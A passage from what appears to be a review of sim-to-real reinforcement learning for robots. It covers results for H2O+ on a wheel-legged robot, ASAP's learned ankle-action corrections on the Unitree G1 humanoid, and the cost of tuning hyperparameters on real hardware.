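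### A wheel-legged robot

Niu and colleagues tested H2O+ on soft carpet with a 12 kg robot that balances on two wheeled legs. The real data were 16,588 transitions, or about 90 seconds, recorded under human control.

| Method | Standing still | Moving forward at 0.2 m per second |
|---|---|---|
| Soft actor-critic in the simulator | Fell within 3 seconds | Fell within 4 seconds |
| DARC | Fell within 3 seconds | Fell within 4 seconds |
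| H2O | Fell within 3 seconds | Fell within 4 seconds |
| IQL on the real data alone | Balanced for over 30 seconds, drifting up to 1.6 m | Balanced, but moved backwards |
| H2O+ | Balanced for over 30 seconds, within 0.2 m | Held the target speed |

Training on 90 seconds of real data without a simulator thus worked better than three methods that used a simulator. H2O+ did better still. It learns state values from the real data alone and blends them into the critic's estimates for simulated transitions, with a weight of 10%. It keeps H2O's density-ratio weights but drops the penalty on estimated values. In a simulated test with double gravity, removing the density-ratio weights lowered the return from 6,861 to 5,579, while removing the blending lowered it only to 6,738.

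DARC failed here, but two related reward penalties worked on real robots, DARS with a disabled leg and DARA on stairs. A robot can learn to rely less on one bad leg, but it can't avoid carpet that is always under its wheels. PAR and DADiff, the newer penalties described earlier, were tested only in simulators.

### Learned action corrections

Gao, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *ASAP*, worked with the Unitree G1, a 1.35-metre humanoid with 23 controlled joints. They trained policies in simulation to copy athletic movements from videos of people, with some domain randomisation. Then they ran the policies on the robot, recorded its movements with motion capture and used the recordings to train a correction to the simulator's actions.

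Each training step for the correction places the simulated robot in a recorded state and applies the recorded action plus the correction. The reward is higher the closer the simulated robot comes to the recorded next state, and large corrections are penalized. For the cart with the weak motor, the correction to a command of 1 would be −0.2. The original policy is then trained further in the corrected simulator and runs on the real robot without the correction, as in GAT.

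Correcting all 23 of the robot's joints would have required more than 400 recorded clips. The movements overheated the motors, and two robots broke during data collection. Gao and colleagues therefore corrected only the four ankle joints, whose mechanical linkage the simulator models poorly, and found that 100 clips were enough.

Compared with the uncorrected policy, ASAP reduced the average error in body position from 61 to 50 mm on a kick, and from 159 to 112 mm on a basketball celebration that was not in the correction's training data. Gao and colleagues compared ASAP with other ways of using target data only in transfers between simulators. In one simulator, ASAP completed all of the hardest motions, while a method that corrected next states instead of actions completed two thirds of them.

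In simulation, increasing the data from 4,300 to 43,000 samples made the correction more accurate on new movements, but reduced the finished policy's error by only 0.65%.

Later papers differ on whether to collect real data. *SPARR* (2026) learns corrections for an assembly robot from real trials. It adds random changes to the simulator policy's actions and keeps the successful attempts as demonstrations. *SENTINEL* (2025) trains a humanoid's corrections entirely in simulation under domain randomisation. *TAM* (2026), a paper on robot manipulation, argues that corrections like those of GAT and ASAP usually depend on one policy, task or round of data collection, so a new policy may need new recordings. Its module learns to adjust motor torques from pairs of ideal and disturbed simulated runs, so it doesn't need new real recordings for each task.

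### Combined shifts and costly evaluation

Lyu and colleagues' benchmark changes one property of a robot at a time, but the G1 differs from its simulator in its sensors, body model and motors at once. An engineer who tries to measure each cause of the mismatch may choose the wrong causes. In ASAP's simulated tests, Gao and colleagues fitted the robot's mass, centre of mass and motor settings to target data. In both target simulators, the resulting policies had larger position errors on the hardest movements than policies with no adaptation. A learned action correction doesn't need to separate the causes, though it has the same limits as GAT.

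Testing can also use more robot time than learning. The first round of GAT on the NAO used 50 of its 65 real walks to evaluate candidates. Most methods in this field have settings that researchers choose by trying several values in the target, which is easy when the target is a simulator. DROCO's best β was 0.1 on one hopper task and 1 on one walker task. Qiao and colleagues tried four values each of β and δ. Testing all 16 combinations five times each on a robot would take 80 runs, during which the motors might heat up enough to change which combination is best.
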